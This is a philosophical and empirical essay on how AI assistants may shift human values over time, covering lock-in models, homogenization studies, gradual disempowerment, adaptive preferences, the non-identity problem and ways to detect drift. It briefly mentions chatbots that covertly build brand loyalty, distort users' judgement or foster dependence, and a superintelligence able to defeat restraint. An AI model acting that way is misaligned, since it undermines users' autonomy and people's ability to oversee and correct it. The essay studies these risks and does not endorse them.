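Genetic change in people takes many generations, but culture can change within one. AI models change faster still. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a year of chat records from one website, where users talked to three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three of GPT-4. At three versions a year, a child would meet more than fifty versions of an assistant before turning 18.

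Frequent updates do not in themselves carry people far from where they started. That depends mostly on what each new version learns from.

### Fixed and retrained sources

Suppose a number can express how much people care about something, such as privacy, and an AI system always favours the same point on that scale. Each generation takes a share a of its values from the AI and the rest from its parents. Then

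gap after n generations = starting gap × (1 − a)ⁿ

At a = 0.3, 70% of the gap between people's average and the AI's position is left after one generation, 49% after two and about 17% after five. The average keeps moving closer to the AI's position but never passes it, so anyone who examines the AI can tell where the process will end.

Now suppose developers retrain the AI on people's current views, and each retraining adds a small bias b in the same direction. The new version sits a distance b from the people it learned from. They move a share a of that distance towards it, the developers retrain it on their changed views, and it again sits b ahead of them. So

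shift after n updates = n × a × b

If the bias is 0.1 standard deviations and people move 5% of the way between updates, each update shifts them by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary survey to detect. At four updates a year, they would shift by half a standard deviation in 25 years, and nothing in the formula stops the shift there.

This result assumes that everyone takes the same share from the AI and that the bias keeps the same size and direction. If each update's bias were equally likely to point in either direction, most of the shifts would cancel, and the typical total after 100 updates would be 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.5. The formula also assumes that people have no values of their own to return to.

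*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) drops that last assumption in a model of writing style. Each writer has a fixed preferred style, and their actual style drifts towards a mixture of that and the AI's style, with a weight λ on the AI's. If developers retrain a shared AI on what people write, without adding any bias, everyone's style settles. If all writers have the same λ, the AI ends up at the average of their preferred styles. Adding a bias b at each full retraining would shift people's average style by a total of λ/(1 − λ) × b, or 0.43b at λ = 0.3, however many updates followed.

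An adult may well have lasting preferences of this kind, but a newborn has none. If each generation starts from the previous generation's shifted preferences, the average moves by another 0.43b every generation, again with no end point. This drift would be much slower than one that grows with the number of updates.

Experiments with chains of learners show how much a small bias can affect the outcome. Each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideally rational learners ends up at whatever the learners expected before they saw any examples, wherever the chain starts. In an experiment with people, chains learning how one quantity depended on another settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations. *Computational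 Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation of 300 generations of small neural networks, in which a bias in how individuals learned was enough to produce a regular pattern in the meanings of quantity words from a random start.

### When people and an AI trust each other too much

Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to dislodge. Qiu and colleagues model how it could arise among one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors but are right on average. At every step, the AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so the group counts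 the same evidence repeatedly.

Let λ₁ be the trust that the AI gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the trust that each person gives the AI's. Trust of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person takes on λ₂ of it. The AI then takes back λ₁ of that from each of N − 1 people, so the amount that returns is

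(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled evidence and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors are then never corrected, and the group becomes more and more certain of a false number.

With one AI and 100 people, N is 101. If both kinds of trust are 0.1, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If both are 0.11, the result is 1.21 and the group locks in, while if both are 0.09, it is 0.81 and the group reaches the truth.

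Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it is weak only if the AI trusts each person as much in a large group as in a small one. They acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If the AI averaged the 100 people's beliefs, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people gave the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence implied. The theorem also does not establish how wrong the final belief will be. Random errors in the first measurements partly cancel across 100 people, so the group might lock in a number close to the truth.

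To study opinions, which have no true value, the team ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the people revised their views. Another model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

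All four groups converged on a position near 0.1 or 0.9. Plain averaging would have kept each group near its starting average, but one moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, so the way the language model summarised or revised opinions must have shifted them, much as the bias b does. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, saw no new evidence and all ran on the same model, so real people would probably converge less.

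### What a year of chat records shows

Qiu and colleagues then looked for a loss of diversity in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

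Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise as people learn to use a versatile tool in more ways. Their case for a feedback loop relies more on timing. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes they could test, though one alternative measure gave weak evidence of an upward turn at one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

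The team calls this early-stage evidence and does not know why the drops occurred. People may have brought different tasks to the new versions, and OpenAI may not have trained those versions on these conversations. The messages also reflect only what people raise with a chatbot, which can narrow while their beliefs stay as varied as before. Randomized trials could settle some of this, and Qiu and colleagues point out that chatbot companies are best placed to run them.

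### Narrower language, and perhaps narrower ideas

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that language models reduce variety in style, perspective and reasoning. A model trained to predict the next word favours common continuations over rare ones, and its training text overrepresents English-speaking and affluent people. When people adopt the model's phrasing and developers train later models on the resulting text, common forms can become even more common.

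*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes how machine translation systems mostly turned the English word "president" into the masculine French *président*. In an experiment with repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Languages have always lost words, but they also gain them, and one estimate from digitised books is that English gains about 8,500 a year. Vanmassenhove argues that language models, as companies now train them, mostly remove variety without replacing it.

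AI help can also change what a piece of writing argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them an AI assistant. Heavy use of the assistant was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on it, and may have cared less about the question to begin with.

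A second test did not have this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 and had models from three companies revise them, using the expert feedback the students had received at the time. The models made large changes in one shared direction, even when the researchers asked them only to correct grammar, whereas the students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions. Under the retraining formula, small shifts add up only if the bias is consistent in this way.

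*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names but not in their approach to the problem. The most extreme case was the arbitrary number that programmers choose to make random processes repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set one used 42, an old programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch suggests that contestants still choose the approach themselves and leave the rest to the AI. If so, approaches will become more alike once people leave those to the AI too.

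Some apparent convergence comes from the way it is measured. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that with some software the result mostly reflects how long the texts are. An earlier analysis of six million Reddit comments had suggested that conservatives, but not liberals, began to sound more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of that difference remained. When they corrected for length, the difference disappeared, and the two groups had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. Experiments that compare texts of similar length are less vulnerable to this error than studies of whole websites over several years.

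### When institutions no longer need people

People's values could also lose influence over society without changing much. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in 2025, calling it *gradual disempowerment*. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, an institution can do well with less regard for what people want.

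Losses in one area make the others harder to defend. People who earn less have less political influence, and a culture produced mainly by AI might teach them to accept both losses. This inverts Butler's argument from dependence. The process doesn't require any AI to seize power, and people may be unable to reverse it by the time they object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and assumes that people hardly react. In the past, people did react. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. People often resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, a response psychologists call *reactance*. The United States, China and the European Union also regulate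 AI differently, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

This is a good objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to the predicted outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while institutions still need people's work.

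People might use capable, obedient AI systems to notice and reverse their own loss of influence if those systems worked for them. But a company's AI would normally pursue the company's interests, and a ministry's AI the ministry's. Those interests can differ from the public's even if every system does what its owner wants.

### AI that children inherit

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey considers a much longer timescale, on which people and AI might become a single unit of evolution, as separate microbes once merged to form complex cells. Present AI systems do not reproduce, but they persist and companies keep improving them. They could therefore become a lasting part of the environment people grow up in and affect who does well and has children, as tools and language have. AI systems might also begin to copy themselves and evolve, and then form partnerships with people.

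Rainey suggests that children could inherit AI from their parents. If institutions gave every child an AI derived from the ones their parents had used, families would differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would resemble their parents in both. If some combinations of person and AI left more descendants than others, natural selection would act on the combination and could favour people and AI becoming more dependent on each other.

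The main difficulty is that AI would have to pass down family lines largely intact. Parents already hand down devices, accounts and settings, but Rainey counts this only as cultural transmission. When a company replaces everyone's model several times a year, it also erases any differences between families that the old model contained, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Stored memories and personal settings might survive, but they would have to consistently affect how many children people have, over centuries. Rainey calls the analysis speculative. The idea of AI as a lasting environment is more plausible because it requires only that each generation of children grow up with AI.

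### What could hold drift back

Competition between models reduces drift only if their biases differ enough to cancel out, as the biases of many separate teachers partly do. Current models seem too similar for that. The models that revised the student essays came from three companies, and so did the chatbots that moved adults' values in nearly the same direction.

Personalised models may preserve more variety. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing style, a shared AI with λ = 0.3 reduces the differences between people's writing to 70% of the differences between their preferred styles. If each person instead has an AI that takes two-thirds of its feedback from that person and the rest from everyone, the figure is 87.5%. But personalised models that share a bias could still move everyone in one direction while leaving them nearly as different from one another as before.

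Dissenters can limit how far values drift. Suppose 10% of people never adopt the AI's values, everyone else eventually follows it completely, and developers train each version on everyone's views equally. The followers' values then stop shifting at ten times the bias of a single update. If 1% dissent, the limit is a hundred times the bias. A small minority can stop the drift, but only after it has gone a long way, and only if their children keep dissenting and developers don't discard their views as noise.

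Migration helps in a similar way, because newcomers bring values from elsewhere that people can compare with their own. It helps much less if the same few models serve every country, since the newcomers' values will have drifted too.

Young people may also find their parents' AI-assisted manners embarrassing and rebel, which could reverse a visible fashion, but they are unlikely to rebel against a change that nobody has noticed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes research by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew as people interacted repeatedly with an AI, without the participants realising how much the AI had contributed. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which tested texts that had passed through 100 rounds of AI transmission, concludes that the process filters information in ways people can miss or even reward.

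For beliefs about facts, the best protection is contact with reality. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that chains of learners drift towards what they already expect when each sees only its predecessor's output. Letting learners check the evidence themselves should therefore help. Having to use what they learn helps too. In experiments that *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reviews, invented languages degenerated when people only passed them on, but remained expressive when people also had to use them to communicate. The Kaggle contests may have kept approaches varied for a similar reason, since a program that just resembled the others would not win.

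Experience corrects values much less than it corrects factual beliefs. A bridge built on false beliefs may fall down, but a population that has come to care too little about privacy or friendship gets no comparable sign of its mistake. People might eventually take loneliness or abuse of power as a warning, but they would judge how serious these problems were by the values they held by then.

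## Whether change is a harm when the changed people approve

Suppose a caretaker makes a population easier to please over forty years, and nearly all of them tell pollsters they don't mind. They may be sincere, and may be right, but their approval cannot settle whether anyone wronged them. They would give the same answer whether the change had improved their lives or had only stopped them caring about what they lost.

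The answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divides theories about this into three kinds. On *hedonistic* theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. On *desire-fulfilment* theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On *objective list* theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If happiness or fulfilled desire is all that counts, the contented population may be doing very well.

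### When satisfied desires mislead

Parfit tested desire theories with an imaginary drug. It gives no pleasure, but anyone who has taken it wakes each morning with a strong desire for another dose and has a lifetime supply. If satisfying each desire makes a life better, then addicting someone to this drug does them an enormous favour, which Parfit thought plainly false. A desire theorist can reply that what matters is a person's desires about their life as a whole, and few people want to live as addicts. This reply answers the drug case but doesn't address an optimizer that also shapes what kind of life people want.

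*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raise their lifetime well-being. The post argues that the pill could leave someone worse off if they would rather stay true to those attachments. Most people would probably agree before taking it, but afterwards they would be glad they took it. A desire theory of well-being needs a rule for which judgement counts. Anyone who writes a formal objective for an AI system faces the same choice.

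Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, distinguishes between treating a person's satisfaction as the thing that matters and using it to rank other things, such as meals or homes. The two uses can disagree. Suppose a resident of a care home rates a good dinner at 6 and a poor one at 3. After a year of cheerful encouragement, the resident rates them at 9 and 7, and the home switches to the poor dinner. Satisfaction has risen from 6 to 7, but the resident still prefers the good dinner, so the food is now worse by both the earlier and the later preferences. The distinction can therefore settle some cases without choosing between a person's earlier and later selves, but only if the person's ranking stays the same. It does not identify a harm when someone who loved documentaries comes to prefer clips.

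The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how preferences change for bad reasons. *Sour grapes* starts from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But it thinks them sour only because it cannot have them, so its opinion is a poor reason for leaving it without. Elster called a preference formed by adjusting to limited options an *adaptive preference*. Elster's book of the same name considers the extreme case. If people's preferences adapted to anything, every action would satisfy them, and the aim of satisfying them would no longer help anyone choose what to do. An optimizer with enough influence over its users would be close to that position.

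Sen was concerned with people whom poverty or oppression had taught to expect little, such as "the hopeless destitute" and "the tamed housewife". They may stop desiring something because they have no hope of getting it, yet still value it. A person can say without contradiction that they value something and have learned to be happy without it. Sen therefore treats desires as evidence of what people value, but evidence that is biased against those who have been treated worst.

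The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reported a case of this kind in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001), she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy, even when they belong to the people the policy is meant to help. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should make sure people are able to be healthy, educated and politically active, and then leave them free to decline these opportunities.

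Other philosophers think this way of talking underrates the poor. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader holds that outsiders should treat oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among the few options they have. A mother who eats last may know she is hungry and have judged that a quarrel would leave her worse off. In that case her preferences haven't adapted, and she would take a better option if someone offered it, so her situation can count as bad even under a desire theory. This is a good reason to offer people better options before deciding that they have been conditioned, but it helps less with a person who would now turn the better option down.

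### Harm despite contentment

If health is good for an animal in itself, a cheerful Bulldog that cannot breathe properly is badly off. A hedonist could well agree, because a dog that wakes up choking has bad experiences even if its owner misjudges them. The Bulldog is therefore not a clean test of whether a contented creature can be harmed.

Blind hens may cope better than sighted hens in crowded sheds, so a farmer could in principle improve the flock's experience by breeding birds that cannot see. Most people reject the idea, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say why. If only experience counts, the blind hens are better off. Someone who thinks that sight is good for a hen can object that the farmer should have improved the shed instead of breeding birds to tolerate it.

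Sen's own standard is what people can do and be. He uses *functionings* for the living conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished, and *capabilities* for the ability to achieve them. Neither depends on mood or is the same as having plenty. In one of Sen's examples, a man buys and eats more food than his poorer neighbour but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. An AI that supplied people generously could likewise leave them able to do less. Sen also values happiness, but he denies that it is the only thing of value.

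The usual objection to objective accounts of well-being is that someone has to decide what goes on the list of valued things. Sen can avoid part of this problem, because a life with more of one valued thing and no less of any other is better however one weighs them. A Pug with a clear airway and the same temperament would pass that test. Most of the changes people fear from AI would not, because they involve trade-offs, such as less company in exchange for less loneliness. Someone must then decide how much each is worth. Objective accounts are therefore convincing about breathing and nutrition but much less so about a waning interest in privacy or long films. People also have to apply these accounts, and after forty years of influence their judgment may have changed along with everyone else's.

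### Whom does breeding a Bulldog harm?

Even a clear case of poor health raises a puzzle when the cause is breeding. Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, sets it out for a Bulldog from a line of champions. The dog will probably have trouble breathing and die young, but its owners care for it well and its life is worth living, meaning that the good states in it outweigh the bad. The argument then runs as follows:

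1. To harm an individual is to make it worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. If the breeder had chosen healthier parents, a different dog would have been born, and this one would never have existed.
3. Since its life is worth living, this dog is not worse off than if it had never existed.
4. Therefore breeding it did not harm it.

This is the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit explored in detail in 1984. In a human version that Palmer adapts from him, a woman with a short-lived illness conceives now, knowing that her child will probably be disabled. If she had waited three months, she would have had a healthy child, but a different one. Most people think she should have waited, yet it is hard to name anyone she harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* still counts this among the most challenging problems in population ethics.

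The problem also arises without deliberate breeding. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. An AI that affects who meets whom, or when couples have children, also changes who is born. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it, so nobody could complain that it had left them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

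Some philosophers reply that such choices harm somebody else, such as siblings who get less of their parents' time. Palmer finds this unconvincing for animals, since people usually breed them for their own benefit. Another reply is to stop asking about particular individuals. Just as a couple can leave their car to their fourth child before that child exists, a breeder might owe good health to "next year's puppies", whichever dogs they turn out to be. Palmer objects that every possible Bulldog puppy has the same defect, because it comes with the face breeders want. That holds for anyone who insists on a very flat face, but someone who wants a small, affectionate dog can choose one without the defect, as the crosses between Pugs and longer-nosed breeds show.

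One could also drop the assumption that harm requires a comparison. Gardner (2014) argues in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* that creating someone can harm them even if their life is well worth living. One could support this by saying that an event harms an individual if it puts them in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. Struggling for breath, for example, seems bad enough in itself to count.

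Palmer tests this idea on an imaginary breed of dog, created for families whose children soon tire of pets, that lives happily for two years and then dies within weeks. It is hard to say what is bad about such a life without mentioning that other dogs live longer. But if harm is judged by what is normal for the species, it would disappear once short-lived dogs became the norm. This flaw is serious when a whole population changes slowly, because a caretaker that alters everyone also alters what is normal.

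Palmer thinks the most promising reply is *impersonal*. The world is worse if breeders produce sick dogs when they could have produced healthy ones, even though no particular dog is worse off. This explains what is wrong with breeding the Bulldog, but it has awkward consequences. It makes breeding the short-lived dogs acceptable if those families would otherwise have no dog at all. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, it also favours an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Palmer also considers blaming the breeder's attitude rather than the result, but if the breeder has harmed no one, it is unclear what is wrong with the attitude.

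Palmer concludes that no reply is fully satisfactory, but still thinks it is wrong to breed unhealthy dogs when healthier ones are possible. That seems right, and the impersonal reply is enough for most practical decisions about Bulldogs, but it is less helpful with people bred for contentment. If welfare is happiness, the contented generation is the better one to create, so anyone who objects must first show that there is more to a good life than happiness.

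None of this is a defence for a caretaker that changes people who already exist. Palmer imagines a scientist who could either breed mice that will develop cancer or give healthy mice a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. Only the drugged mice could have lived healthy lives, so only they are worse off in the ordinary sense. Palmer doubts that this difference matters morally, which is a reason to distrust the argument about the Bulldog. *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (2018) likewise limits the puzzle to misfortunes built into a life from its beginning. A user whom a chatbot makes dependent, or a pupil whom a tutor teaches to give up early, already existed and could have turned out otherwise. The puzzle therefore arises for embryo selection but not for most of the ways AI could soon influence people.

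### A kind master

A caretaker might also wrong people without lowering their welfare. Sparrow (2023) argues this in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replying to Minsky's remark about pets. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and that people would not be free even under the reliably benevolent superintelligence that many who worry about superintelligence hope to build.

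The argument rests on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. One party *dominates* another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. The ability to interfere is enough, so a master who never gives an order still dominates those under him. Laws need not dominate anyone, provided that citizens can contest them and, as a last resort, remove the government. A superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to restrain it would fail that condition, however well it behaved.

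A defender of friendly AI can say that the system would only carry out people's decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow accepts that AI can serve as a tool in this way, but replies that the decision to obey would still be the system's own. His case is weaker if the defender then supposes that the system's design makes it incapable of wanting to disobey. He concedes that this possibility strains ordinary ideas about freedom and agency, and relies instead on doubting that anyone could build such a limit. He adds that fixed motives would be dangerous if the system's idea of people's interests came to differ from their own. These doubts about engineering are reasonable, but they don't settle whether a system that truly could not turn on people would dominate them.

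Pettit's definition may also be too strict. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that it implies nobody is ever free, because enough of one's fellow citizens could always band together and ignore the law. Sparrow could answer that people can form alliances against a faction of rough equals, whereas no alliance could counter a superintelligence. That is plausible, but it makes freedom a matter of degree, which can be weighed against other things. People accept some dependence on surgeons and pilots because they get a great deal in return. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

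The argument about domination is most useful for systems well short of superintelligence, where the master is usually the company or government that runs the AI. Law and design can affect whether people can contest and reverse the master's decisions. People's feelings are a less reliable guide to whether they are dominated. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", in which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow notes that this test reveals domination only if people have an accurate sense of where they stand, and a population that had learned not to mind its master would pass it.

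### Which changes are legitimate

People change one another's preferences all the time, and much of this is welcome. Franklin and colleagues distinguish *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what one's own preferences should be, from preferences about how they change. A man may want to like jazz but not want to be hypnotised into it. Tests based on meta-preferences include whether people consented beforehand and whether they would endorse the change on informed reflection. A test based on preferences about the process is whether anyone manipulated them. These tests all sound reasonable but give different results for a child who learns to read, an adult who slides into dependence on a chatbot, and a generation bred for contentment.

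Prior consent works best as a test of whether a change is legitimate when the person changed is an adult. Someone who signs up for a programme to stop smoking has asked for a change in what they want. But an adult who now consults a chatbot before every serious conversation with their spouse probably agreed, two years earlier, only to some help with difficult emails. Agreeing to each small step since then does not amount to agreeing to the result. Children cannot meaningfully consent to learning to read, yet teaching them to read is about as legitimate as influence gets, so consent cannot be necessary. Consent is also impossible when a generation is bred for certain traits, because its members do not exist when the traits are chosen.

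Asking whether people would endorse a change on informed reflection gives a sensible answer for learning to read, since nearly every literate adult is glad to have learned. It also gives a sensible answer for dependence, which need not be bad (people depend on glasses). An adult who depends on a chatbot should find out what the habit has displaced and whether the company encouraged it to keep customers, then think it over, preferably without the chatbot's help. If they still approve, outsiders have little ground for complaint.

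A generation bred for certain traits would approve of the change because somebody had designed it to. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a similar difficulty that the philosopher Marilyn Friedman raised. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she were the kind of wife who did. If we defer to her considered view of herself, she should suppress her reluctance. Yet the reluctance looks more like her own than the view does, because her upbringing produced the view. People can't correct an influence by reflecting on it if it has already shaped the standards they reflect with.

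Colburn looks at how a preference arose. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and argues that *covert influence* undermines it. An influence is covert if it explains the preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people leave wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the advertisements, they will either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements will no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

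Colburn objects to desires that adapt to a person's limits without the person knowing why, as when the fox comes to see the grapes it cannot reach as sour. He does not object to all unconscious influence, because hunger and tiredness also produce desires that nobody consciously chose. He also does not object to adapting openly, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to enjoy swimming and knows why the new taste is forming.

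Teaching a child to read passes this test, because a teacher can explain the reasons for it and the child will still want to read. A service probably fails if it quietly makes other people seem less satisfying so that users come back. The generation bred for contentment is again the hard case, because its members could read the full history of the breeding programme and remain content. Nobody tricked them, and although they did not choose the genes behind their temperament, neither does anyone else.

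This generation differs from the others in how its contentment affects its judgement. Some inherited contentment would be welcome, as when parents choose an embryo with a lower risk of severe depression. In the care home, raising both ratings by three points would have made the resident happier and left the difference between a good dinner and a poor one just as obvious. Instead, the ratings moved closer together, and if they met, the resident would have no reason to complain about anything the kitchen served. Such a change leaves people unable to find out that it was a mistake. Learning to read makes them better able to find out, since a reader can come across arguments against the school. This fourth criterion gives the right answer in all three cases, but it assumes that the ability to notice and object is worth having even for people who do not miss it. That assumption is an entry on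 an objective list, and it seems impossible to condemn the breeding programme without at least one such entry.

### Moral progress and the power to object

History gives a reason to object to any rule against changing people's values. A Gallup poll found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and by 2021 the figure was 94%. An AI built in 1958 to protect American values from drift would have counted this change as a failure, and one built in 1750 might have defended slavery. Present values presumably include errors that later generations will find just as shocking, so preserving them could do great harm.

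The shift in American racial attitudes since 1958 is a decisive argument against freezing values, but it does not make every change an improvement. People who call the shift progress are judging by the values it produced, and a population bred for contentment would call its own history progress in the same way. A better defence of the shift is that it gave a hearing to people who had been objecting all along. Black Americans did not need new values to know that the old laws wronged them. They argued, marched and went to court, and other Americans could answer them in public. Laws, television and the deaths of older people also played a part, but the shift still left people better able to object to later wrongs. The ability to dispute values therefore deserves protection more than any particular set of values does.

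This ability is also the main difference between people and dogs, and people have often kept it despite long efforts to make them accept their place. Enslaved people rebelled despite being taught for generations to obey, and the women Nussbaum met began to make demands once they saw that their condition could change.

The difference lasts only as long as people keep the ability, and they could lose it even without becoming content. If they relied on one company's assistant to put their grievances into words and to tell them what others were complaining about, they could still dislike their situation but find it much harder to learn that others felt the same.

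## How drift could be detected and stopped

People who no longer mind a change will not complain about it, so someone has to look for drift. That person needs a baseline that the AI system has not altered and a measure that it does not control, and someone must have the power to act on the results. VetCompass supplied a baseline and a measure for dogs, but it gave nobody power over breeding.

### What companies already record

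Satisfaction scores cost a company almost nothing and are available immediately. They can reveal when a service has become slow, rude or wrong. But they cannot distinguish a better service from users who have become easier to please, and a system trained to raise the scores has some control over them. Worse conversations can even score higher. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's judgement received more thumbs-up than average.

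A company could also search the conversations themselves. Sharma and colleagues did this, but they looked at one conversation at a time to protect privacy, which makes slow influence hard to see. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions signs of depression ten times. Ten mentions in a single sitting may be curiosity, but the same mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may mean the person is in trouble. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so software that ignores the dates cannot distinguish them.

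A chatbot might build up a user's liking for a brand over many sessions without ever sending a message that looks like an advertisement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that the user then has nothing specific to notice or contest.

Following each person's conversations over years would help, but it would create a detailed private record of how their mind had changed, which could also be used to change it further. The advertising paper suggests that sellers could charge for slow influence based on *lift surveys*, which compare the attitudes of people who saw a campaign with those of people who didn't. Television advertisers have used such surveys for decades. Companies may therefore build the tools a regulator needs, though their purpose would be to prove to advertisers that the influence worked.

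### Asking people what they value

A survey body could ask a new random sample the same questions about values every year. This would detect a shift in the average even if nobody had complained about it, but it would not identify the cause. The way questions are asked can also affect the answers, so their wording and order have to stay the same. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information.

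The interviewer should not be a chatbot. The conversations that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people's reported values by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, while the retrained AI in the earlier example shifted people by only 0.02 in a year. The effect of a conversation is temporary, but it would be strongest while people were answering. A survey company that switched from human interviewers to a chatbot, or from one model to the next, could produce an apparent change in values twenty times as large as the real one.

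A survey question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. Suppose people report an average of four close friends in both 2025 and 2045. If many of them count a chatbot by 2045, the average is unchanged even though they have fewer human friends. Questions about events, such as how many evenings someone spent with another person last week, are less prone to this problem. Similarly, dog owners were more accurate about specific signs than about "breathing problems".

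Another remedy is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. Once they adjusted for how each group rated the same invented citizens, the order reversed. A survey on loneliness could describe a widower who sees his daughter once a month. If people in 2045 consider him less lonely than people in 2025 did, their standard has changed. But that change may itself be the drift, so researchers should publish the raw answers as well as the adjusted ones.

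Software could estimate people's traits from what they write, without questionnaires. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations at best, partly because someone who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. They also warn that the established questionnaires have a Western bias, which matters if a single set is used for users everywhere.

### Testing people without the tool

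The researchers in the Turkish school trial found the harm only because they tested pupils without GPT-4. Tests of unaided ability can also track changes across a whole population. In the early 1970s the US government began testing samples of schoolchildren in reading and mathematics, using questions that stayed largely the same so that it could compare pupils decades apart.

Ability tests do not measure values, and a lower score is not always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. By that standard, the most useful tests would cover reading a long argument, checking a claim and writing a complaint, all without help, because people who lost these abilities would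 find it harder to object to anything else.

### Archives, diversity and audits

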